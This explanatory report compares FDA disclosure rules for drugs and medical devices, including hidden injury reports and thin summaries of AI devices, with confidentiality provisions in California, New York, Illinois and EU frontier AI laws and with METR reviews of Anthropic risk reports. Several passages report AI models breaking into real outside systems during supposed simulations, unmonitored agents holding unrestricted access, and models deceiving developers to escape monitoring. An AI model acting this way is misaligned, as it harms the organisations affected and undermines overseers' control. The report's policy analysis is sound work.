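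| | 510(k), class I or II device | PMA, class III device | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the filing before a decision | Public, unless the company obtains a temporary exception | Secret, unless already public | Secret, unless already public |
| Summary of the evidence | Within 30 days of clearance | On approval or denial | On approval |
| Full safety and effectiveness data | Open once the FDA has classified the device | Open if the application or approval ends, or the FDA moves the device to a lower class, but only if the data are not business secrets | Normally open when a generic copy is possible |

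A company filing a 510(k) can also skip the summary and promise instead to send its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks.

The rules make the data on an ordinary class II device more open than the data on a new drug, but hardly anyone sees the device data. *FDA AI Search* (2026), which describes a search tool for the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list in July 2025, reports that the whole submission was available for only about 1 percent of them. The FDA had released those files under FOIA after removing proprietary information. Few people may have requested the other files, so the low percentage doesn't show that the agency refused to release them.

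A drug's full data can become public once a generic version could be approved. Class III devices have no equivalent date, so the full data for a successful device can stay secret indefinitely. The FDA releases a detailed summary, even if it formally denies approval, along with test protocols, adverse reaction reports and correspondence, with any business secrets removed.

Statutes also restrict device data more tightly than drug data. According to an FDA rule reproduced in FindLaw's *General information*, the Trade Secrets Act and section 301(j) protect both drug and device filings. For devices, Congress added section 520(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which forbids the FDA to disclose information from PMA files that falls under Exemption 4, with a few exceptions such as the required summaries. Daval and Kesselheim's proposal to release confidential commercial information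 by regulation would therefore be much harder to carry out for class III devices. Under section 520(h), the FDA must also wait six years after approving a device before it can rely on the data in that file to approve a competitor's device.

### Injury reports outside the public database

For about two decades, the FDA also kept millions of reports about devices already on sale out of public view, mostly for reasons other than business secrecy. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve their devices. The agency publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE.

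In the late 1990s, about 15 reviewers received thousands of reports each month, many of them nearly identical. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, found reading them one by one "mind-numbing", according to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*. The agency responded with alternative summary reporting, which let a manufacturer request an exemption for well-known problems with a particular device. An exempt manufacturer sent the FDA a spreadsheet of those events every quarter, half-year or year instead of filing individual reports in MAUDE. Reviewers could still look for new problems or sudden increases.

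Exempting devices was a sensible way to save reviewers' time. At first the FDA published the list of exempt devices, but it stopped as the program grew. Jeff Shuren, who headed the agency's device center, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that it granted 108 exemptions in all.

#### The 2019 investigation

In March 2019 Kaiser Health News, now KFF Health News, exposed the program. Its reporters had searched public records for indirect references to exemptions and questioned the FDA for months. They found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal files since 2016.

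Doctors could not see most malfunction reports about surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the internal one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an appendix operation, searched MAUDE for similar cases and found none. Yet more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Even Robert Califf, the commissioner who had allowed the approval of Exondys 51, told the reporters he had never heard of the program.

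Other exemptions covered more serious events. Makers of pelvic mesh could file one public injury report covering as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Edwards Lifesciences used summaries to report more than 1,800 deaths among patients with its Sapien 3 heart valve. The company said this prevented duplicate reports of the same case. Duplicates are a problem when a patient registry removes names, but the FDA could have published the details with a warning about possible duplicates.

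It did that with the alternative summary reports a few months later. KFF Health News' *Device-Safety Experts To FDA* reported that device-safety researchers had called for their release and that Commissioner Scott Gottlieb had said he had no immediate plans to release them. The agency posted the files on June 21, 2019, the date of Brennan's (2019) *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents. The FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists over six million records, but an event can appear in both an original report and a supplement.

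| Device | Incidents in the released files |
|---|---|
| Blood glucose meters | 2.4 million |
| Dental implants | 2.1 million |
| Breast implants | Nearly 500,000 |
| Surgical staplers | More than 66,000 |

The files also recorded 176 deaths. The program was supposed to exclude deaths, except in certain cases involving heart valves, but 59 of the 176 did not qualify for that exception. Manufacturers appeared to have revised only eight of those 59 entries in later summary reports.

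These counts don't measure how dangerous a device is. They depend partly on how often it is used, and many people with diabetes use a glucose meter several times a day. Nobody verifies most reports, and many problems go unreported. The reports are useful mainly for showing what can go wrong and prompting a closer look, but publishing only some of them makes even that difficult. Medtronic publicly reported 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. Anyone who knew only the public figures could have concluded that the staples had suddenly become much worse.

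The FDA said the reports were kept secret because manufacturers had sent them in a format incompatible with MAUDE, so a narrower definition of confidential commercial information would not have opened these files. Companies may still have benefited from the secrecy. A former manager at a device firm told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors their product's short public record.

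#### What replaced the program

The FDA revoked the last exemptions, which 13 manufacturers held for dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes. Under the replacement program, manufacturers can report malfunctions in quarterly summaries, which appear in MAUDE, but they must report deaths and serious injuries individually. More than 5,600 types of device, or 87 percent, qualified when the program began, so a researcher who counts reports instead of the events listed in them will still undercount the events. Companies can also still request other exemptions from the reporting rules, as RAPS noted.

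The released files lacked the codes describing what had happened to patients until the FDA added them in February 2022. The exposure of the stapler reports led the agency more directly to review the safety of staplers, issue new guidance and reclassify the devices to increase oversight.

### What the summaries reveal about AI devices

Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans, and its maker reports a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning that it catches 90 percent of strokes. If the company tested it on 300 scans, 30 of which showed a stroke, the program caught 27. With so few strokes, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 74 and 97 percent. It could be even lower at a hospital with older patients or different scanners.

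A hospital deciding whether to buy the program therefore needs to know how many people the company tested it on and who they were. It also needs to know the program's specificity (the share of stroke-free scans it correctly does not flag) and whether the test used old scans (retrospective) or followed new patients as they arrived (prospective).

Three studies from 2025 counted how often public FDA documents contain such facts. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues) covered 691 devices cleared by July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues) covered 903 devices listed by August 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues) covered all 168 devices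 that the agency authorized in 2024.

| Share of devices with public information on | Lin and colleagues | Windecker and colleagues | Almarie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 24% | 20% | 32% |
| Specificity | 22% | 19% | 29% |
| Patients' race or ethnicity | 4% | Not counted | 15% |
| A prospective study | 8% | 6% | Not counted |

The samples overlap, and the teams defined some items differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the low figures are consistent. Lin and colleagues found a sample size for 47 percent of devices, with a median of 300 people. Their paper does not clearly separate the data companies used to train a model from the data they used to test it, which matters because a model usually performs better on cases it has already learned from.

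Prospective evidence is also scarce in radiology. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a review published in 2025, found such evidence for 5 percent of 717 devices. Only 8 percent had been tested with a person using the software. Without such a test, nobody knows whether doctors will ignore the software's good advice or follow its bad advice.

In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) checked summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on fairness, explainability and four other principles of trustworthy AI. They excluded 586 summaries that contained no relevant evidence. Of the 519 they analyzed, none covered all six principles and about a quarter covered none. Counting the excluded summaries, about 65 percent of the 1,105 covered none. A device may still be safe if its summary covers few or none of the principles,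 since a program can read scans accurately without explaining how.

Reporting has improved in some respects and worsened in others. In the summaries Salih and colleagues analyzed, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36 to 16 percent. Lin and colleagues found that companies had put test data online for 2 percent of devices cleared before 2021 and 28 percent of those cleared from 2021 on, but that the share with a reported safety assessment fell from 37 to 13 percent.

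### Missing evidence and missing disclosure

When a summary lacks a test result, the company may have withheld the result from the public or may never have done the test. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* argues that critics often mistake poor disclosure for poor testing. The preprint draws on its authors' experience developing several FDA-cleared AI devices, so they have an interest in the answer, but the distinction is sound. The counts by Windecker and colleagues can be used to roughly separate the two cases.

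| According to the public documents | Devices | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The company did no clinical performance study | 218 (24%) | There was no such study to disclose |
| Unclear whether it did one | 180 (20%) | The evidence may be missing or merely undisclosed |
| It did a study, of unstated design | 259 (29%) | Evidence exists, but the public lacks a basic fact about it |
| It did a study, of stated design | 246 (27%) | The public has at least an outline |

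Only a stricter testing requirement would produce clinical performance evidence for the 218 devices that never had a clinical performance study, because their files contain no such study to disclose. For the 259 devices that had a study of unstated design, a better summary would be enough to supply the missing information.

The title *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the research behind it. The team linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and three of those trials measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. But the team searched FDA summaries for trial registration numbers and a medical database for articles, so it could have missed studies that companies never disclosed. The true number of devices tested on patient outcomes may well be small too, since the 510(k)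 route seldom requires such trials.

The rules make it hard to infer what a company must have submitted. The FDA's framework is deliberately flexible, and the expected study design varies with the use of the device, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. Because 21 CFR 807.95 opens the safety and effectiveness data on class II devices, researchers could request the files for a random sample of AI devices and compare them with the summaries. Peter Lurie's team did something similar when it compared rejection letters with press releases. The FDA could do the comparison sooner because it already has the files.

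### The case for secrecy and the FDA's guidance

Manufacturers of AI devices have an argument for secrecy that drug companies lack. Once the FDA clears a device, a rival can cite it as the predicate for its own, and a 510(k) clearance brings no period of data exclusivity. Almarie and colleagues found that the predicates cited in 2024 had typically been on the market for only 2.2 years, though some were probably earlier versions of the same company's product. A rival could learn from a complete public file how the company built its model, where it got its training data and which tests satisfied the FDA.

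This is a good reason to redact the model's design and the methods of preparing its training data, which resemble the manufacturing section of a drug file. It may also justify withholding the test scans, because developers could train their software on them and make later results on the same test meaningless. It is a poor reason to hide a program's accuracy or the ages of the patients in its test, since neither shows how to build the program. Makers of 49 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 allowed both sensitivity and specificity to be made public, which makes it harder for other companies to claim that the industry customarily keeps such figures secret.

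The FDA has encouraged fuller disclosure without requiring it. In June 2024 it joined the Canadian and British regulators in issuing transparency principles for devices that use machine learning, covering labeling, user interface design and public disclosures, according to MedDeviceGuide. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. The draft recommends that the public summary describe the data used to develop and test the model. It also suggests a model card, a short standardized description of what a model does and how well it performs.

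Longer summaries will not necessarily be more useful. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess a device's fairness. They say this hypothesis still needs testing. Requiring a fixed list of items, such as the number of patients tested and the results for each major group, would reduce this risk.

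The guidance is not binding, so a company can leave these items out. The FDA could require them by amending the regulation that sets the contents of a 510(k) summary. Because manufacturers write those summaries themselves, FDA staff would have far less to redact than if the agency released whole files.

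## What frontier AI laws let developers keep confidential

The FDA can read the evidence on an AI medical device before it goes on sale, even if the public later sees only a summary. American state laws on frontier AI models require developers to publish some safety evidence, with the developer deciding what to redact, and to report certain incidents to a state office, but they don't require approval before release. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union relies more on documents that developers give to its regulator.

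Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

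| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarizes its risk assessments | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | A summary of training content. Under a voluntary code, also summaries of the safety framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce risk |
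| What they file only with the government | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | As in California | As in California | Incident reports and, under the code, the full framework and model reports |
| Grounds for redacting public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | As in California | As in California | Sensitive commercial information, or details that would weaken safety and security measures |
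| Who else sees the full version | Nobody routinely | Nobody routinely | An outside auditor | The EU's AI Office, under the code |
| Who may contest a redaction | No special procedure, but the attorney general can sue over a noncompliant document | As in California | As in California, and the auditor can object | No special procedure, but anyone may request the regulator's copy |

### California's public documents

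SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53* (2025). The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law counts only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

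The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous and the security of unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's outputs. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the model's risk assessments and their results and states how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. These rules don't cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

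The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 does not define a trade secret, so the term presumably has its general legal meaning, which is much broader than the FDA's definition. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) gives examples of trade secrets from AI companies, including training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work.

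SB 53 does not require the developer to show anyone the unredacted original. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these rules, could argue that an unnecessary redaction made a document noncompliant and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A lawsuit would presumably force the developer to produce the original, but the attorney general would first have to suspect a problem from the redacted version. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have let the attorney general request unredacted copies. The governor vetoed it, mainly because it focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them.

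#### Leaving evidence out without redacting it

A developer may not need to redact much, because the law requires only summaries. Suppose a developer recruits 40 people with no biology training to plan how to make a dangerous virus, and gives half of them access to its model. Those with access complete more of the steps correctly. In its transparency report, the developer might state that the model provided some help but stayed below the developer's danger threshold. It could leave out the number of people, the size of the difference and how it scored the plans. It would not have to explain these omissions, because it would not have redacted anything.

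SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. That should deter a developer from calling a dangerous result reassuring, but it does not ensure that readers get enough detail to check the conclusion. An earlier version of the bill required a description of testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The enacted version requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the listed topics. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, acknowledged that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures.

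### What California's emergency office receives

Developers also use models internally, sometimes long before releasing them. SB 53 requires a large developer's public framework to describe how it manages the resulting risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer's assessments of these risks are not public, but it sends summaries of them to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

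Until September 2025, the bill would have required developers to publish these assessments. Legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The summaries still have some value because they regularly give the state information about models that might never be released. Transparency reports cover only released models, and the most serious risks may appear well before release.

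Reports of critical safety incidents are also exempt from records requests. A developer normally has 15 days to report an incident to the office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which counts even without injury if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

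From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will anonymize and aggregate the information, so a customer may learn that a developer reported a loss of control but not whether that developer made the model the customer uses. State officials may share individual reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

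Employees can also tell the state what a public document leaves out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that there has been a violation of the law, and report it to the attorney general or federal authorities. It does not protect them if they tell the public, and their reports are exempt from records requests.

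#### The reasons for secrecy

California's constitution requires legislators to justify new limits on access to public records. For SB 53, they said that incident reports, internal-use assessments and employee reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This concern is serious, since a report explaining how a model disabled its monitoring, for instance, might help someone make another model do the same before developers could fix the weakness. But the exemption covers the whole report and has no end date, even though the danger may pass once developers fix the weakness and other parts of the report may never have been dangerous.

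The reasons for redacting public documents are partly commercial. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, described publishing the documents in redacted form as a way to protect intellectual property. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported it.

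Companies have a commercial interest in keeping internal assessments private. A risk assessment of an unreleased model could reveal to rivals what the company has achieved, and Hattingh points out that the mere existence of a capability can be a trade secret. Security is a separate reason for some redactions. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help thieves, and the questions in a weapons test might contain dangerous information. Neither reason would normally justify hiding a test's overall result, although a result could sometimes reveal an unannounced capability.

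### New York's amendment and the Illinois auditor

New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing it in March 2026. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the first version required developers to keep detailed test results and send a copy of their safety protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, but let them remove trade secrets from that copy. The draft that Hattingh examined in 2025 also let both offices request the unredacted protocol.

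The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same redaction clause as SB 53. Its sections on transparency, reporting and enforcement give the state no express right to see unredacted documents. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules. The office might try to use its rulemaking power to obtain those documents, though a developer could dispute whether the power extends that far.

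New York is somewhat stricter than California in other respects. Frameworks must describe a developer's practices "in detail", and developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Developers need the office's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The office may also share those summaries with other government bodies.

The law appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports filed under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably apply the exemption anyway, because the law also requires the office to set up a confidential way to submit the summaries. A requester could still try to exploit the error.

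According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's final act also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts. California's legislators had likewise dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030. In Illinois, however, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. The auditor may read the unredacted version of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

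The developer may require the auditor to read the documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These restrictions could slow the work, but they address the concern that showing secrets to an outsider would spread them. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the act's rules on public documents, including the rule that redactions must be necessary. The auditor could therefore report that a company had removed too much without revealing what it removed.

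The developer then publishes the audit report and sends it to the state, again with redactions. The act exempts any unredacted audit report held by the state from records requests, but officials have a right to see only the redacted version. Illinois will therefore have an outside check on redactions, but the officials who enforce the law might not see the disputed passages.

### The European regulator's copy

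The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 78 requires the authorities to respect the confidentiality of the information they receive, including trade secrets.

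The act requires developers to publish little about safety. The main thing developers of general-purpose models must make public is a summary of their training content. A code of practice from July 2025 spells out the safety duties. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must still comply by other means and give the AI Office technical documentation on request.

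A developer that signs gives the AI Office its full safety framework. It also provides a full report on each model that poses systemic risk, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. It may redact the AI Office's copy of the model report only if national security law requires it. The developer publishes summaries of these documents, but only to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summaries may omit sensitive commercial information and details if disclosing them would make the developer's safety or security measures less effective.

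The European regulator therefore sees much more than any American state office, but the code commits developers to publishing less than SB 53 requires. In California, a large developer must publish its framework and summaries of its risk assessments whether or not anyone shows that publication would reduce risk.

The code has no procedure for outsiders to contest what a developer leaves out. But because the AI Office holds the full documents, anyone can request them under the EU's law on access to documents, the law at issue in the PTC and MSD drug cases. The Commission may refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It is uncertain how far that exception would help someone seeking a model report, given the confidentiality duty in Article 78. Californians can't make a similar request for the unredacted version of a framework,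 because the state normally doesn't have it.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had apparently passed no comparable law by early December 2026. In June, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They later reworked part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which would override less state law. The largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, undergo independent audits, and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to Capitol Releases.

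If the bill passes, its redaction rules could matter more than the states' rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

### Hattingh's criticisms and remedies

Julius Hattingh, a doctoral student at Yale Law School, published his criticisms in September 2025, when the laws in California, New York and Illinois were still bills. He also discussed a bill in Michigan. He objected that the bills always put trade secrets ahead of the public's interest in understanding catastrophic risks, though he didn't dispute that AI companies have valuable secrets that deserve protection.

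His first criticism is that a valid trade secret may be the information the public needs. Suppose a developer invents a safety test so simple that a rival could copy it from the basic idea alone. The developer could redact the entire test and still comply with the law, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good.

The second criticism is that the definition of a trade secret is so broad that a company can often find an argument, even a doubtful one, that an embarrassing passage qualifies. Usually only a court can settle whether it does, so if no one can challenge a redaction, the company's claim stands.

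Hattingh proposes a remedy for each problem. A public-interest limit would bar developers from using trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how developers manage them. Developers could still redact for public safety, cybersecurity or national security, so they would not have to publish instructions for a weapon. Legislators could also exempt particular secrets, such as model weights.

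The second remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would submit its redactions to the attorney general with its reasons. If the attorney general disagreed with a redaction, the developer could defend it or suggest another way to give the public the information, and would then publish an updated version. This procedure has precedents in federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking, which make companies defend claims of secrecy. The chemical rules also let members of the public ask for a review.

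Both criticisms still apply to the three state laws as enacted, and none of the laws fully adopts either remedy. The Illinois auditor provides part of the second remedy but cannot order a company to restore a redacted passage. Hattingh also doubted that private auditors, chosen by the developer and occupied with a much wider review, would have the interest or expertise to judge trade secret claims. New York moved further from his proposal by dropping state officials' express right to see unredacted protocols.

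However, Hattingh was criticizing bills that would have required specific details about testing, and the final laws require less. Under SB 53, the developer in his example might omit the new test from its public summary. A limit on redactions would not prevent this, and Hattingh accepts that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to include. Legislators would also need to specify minimum contents, such as what each test measured and how well the model performed.

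Hattingh considers the public-interest limit the more important remedy, partly because it would shape what companies expect from later laws. The contest procedure looks more useful for the documents that developers publish now. A developer applying the limit itself could conclude that the public never needs its secrets, and Hattingh concedes that the limit might make little difference unless redactions can be challenged. The procedure would require the attorney general to hire or borrow technical experts, but the number of documents should be manageable because only a few companies are large enough to face the fullest disclosure duties.

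### How promises made now could limit later laws

How these laws treat secrets could also make later disclosure more expensive. In its Monsanto decision on pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that publishing a trade secret could be a taking if the government had guaranteed its secrecy. Hattingh worries that if laws never override trade secret claims, AI companies will come to expect that protection permanently and have grounds to challenge a stricter law. He finds this ironic because the expert report that inspired SB 53 cited the tobacco industry's concealment of its research as a mistake to avoid.

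He somewhat overstates the legal danger when he writes that the Court struck down part of the pesticide law. The Court only left Monsanto free to seek compensation. A state that breaks an early promise of confidentiality is therefore more likely to face a claim for money than to have its law struck down, although a federal court did block the Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients.

The risk also depends on which information a later law would make public. Suppose that in 2030 California decided to publish both new and old internal-use summaries. A developer would have a weak claim over a summary filed after the change, because it would have known the terms. For a summary filed in 2026, it could point out that the state had set up a confidential channel, limited access to a few officials and exempted the filing from records requests. Those protections are fairly close to a guarantee of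 confidentiality, though the exemption doesn't rule out the state publishing the summary itself. The claim over the originals of redacted frameworks falls somewhere in between, because SB 53 expressly allows the redactions but doesn't guarantee that they will always be allowed.

Hattingh suggests that states could reduce the risk by offering developers a benefit in return for disclosure, such as a registration or protection from some lawsuits. New York and Illinois have already created something similar to a registration. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a current disclosure statement. At present the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the state does not evaluate the model. A court might therefore consider it a much smaller benefit than a pesticide registration. But legislators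 could attach further disclosure duties to this existing requirement.

The laws also give companies some warning that the rules may change, though neither law's update provision mentions secrecy. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions, and New York's new office must propose any changes it thinks the law needs. A legislature that isn't ready to adopt a public-interest limit could still state that the confidentiality rules for future filings may change. That would make it harder for a developer to claim it had expected permanent secrecy.

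## How far the drug cases apply to AI safety evidence

Frontier AI laws leave most of the detailed safety evidence with the developers. Anyone who wants to use the drug cases to argue for opening it has to defend five claims:

1. Companies describe their own safety results selectively.
2. Outside experts find problems that regulators miss.
3. Other legal protections remain once the data are public.
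4. The main cost of disclosure is commercial.
5. Companies must file their evidence to reach the market, so publishing it does not dry up the supply.

The claims about selective reporting and outside experts apply fairly well to AI. The other three apply less well, mainly because some test results are dangerous in themselves and because most AI laws let a developer release a model without approval.

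### Selective accounts of AI safety results

The clearest example so far is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI has sped up its research. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models and gave a fuller private version to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

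The public sentence was accurate, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But many readers would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean comfortably below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The journal article on Study 329 also misled readers about Paxil's benefits more through emphasis than through false figures, though it distorted the evidence far more than Anthropic's sentence did.

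An earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, summarized a survey of staff about how they used the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The error could easily have been innocent, but a reader who had only the summary could not have caught it. METR had larger complaints, including that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model.

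Anthropic has also volunteered facts that a company trying only to look good would have left out. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) picks out several episodes from the August report, including one in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources.

These examples all come from a company that gave evaluators access, so they can't show how selective other developers are. Turner's team could expose the selective publication of antidepressant trials because the FDA had a record of all the trials. No regulator holds a complete set of AI developers' tests, so nobody can yet do the same for AI.

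### What outside reviewers learned from withheld evidence

METR's October 2026 review of another part of the August report is a good test of whether withheld material matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version of the report but left out of the public one led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still agreed that the risk was low.

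The withheld material therefore changed how readers who saw it viewed one important safeguard, but it did not change their overall conclusion. Someone who read only the public report could easily have trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report of its evidence and did not see the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

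The review supports only part of the claim about outside experts. Outsiders who examined the diabetes drug muraglitazar caught a danger the FDA had missed, but the examples METR saw were not ones a regulator had overlooked. METR's reviewers were also experts with special access, so their findings are better evidence for giving qualified outsiders access than for publishing everything.

Withheld evidence doesn't always matter to a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions except where explicitly noted.

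Preparing evidence for an outsider is sometimes enough to uncover a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' activity. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

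#### When readers get only the verdict

When a company gives outside reviewers access to its evidence, readers may still be unable to check the reviewers' conclusions, as became obvious in November. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what it concealed, so readers can't judge for themselves whether two is a better estimate than 1.3 or 3.

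In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR objects to this kind of arrangement in principle. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can get away with hiring the friendly one. Outside scientists would have the same trouble with FDA reviews if they could never see a sponsor's data.

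### What protects a developer after publication

A drug company keeps its patents and data exclusivity after its trial reports become public, but AI law has no counterpart to data exclusivity. If a developer publishes an inexpensive, accurate way to test whether a model deceives its users, a rival can use it immediately.

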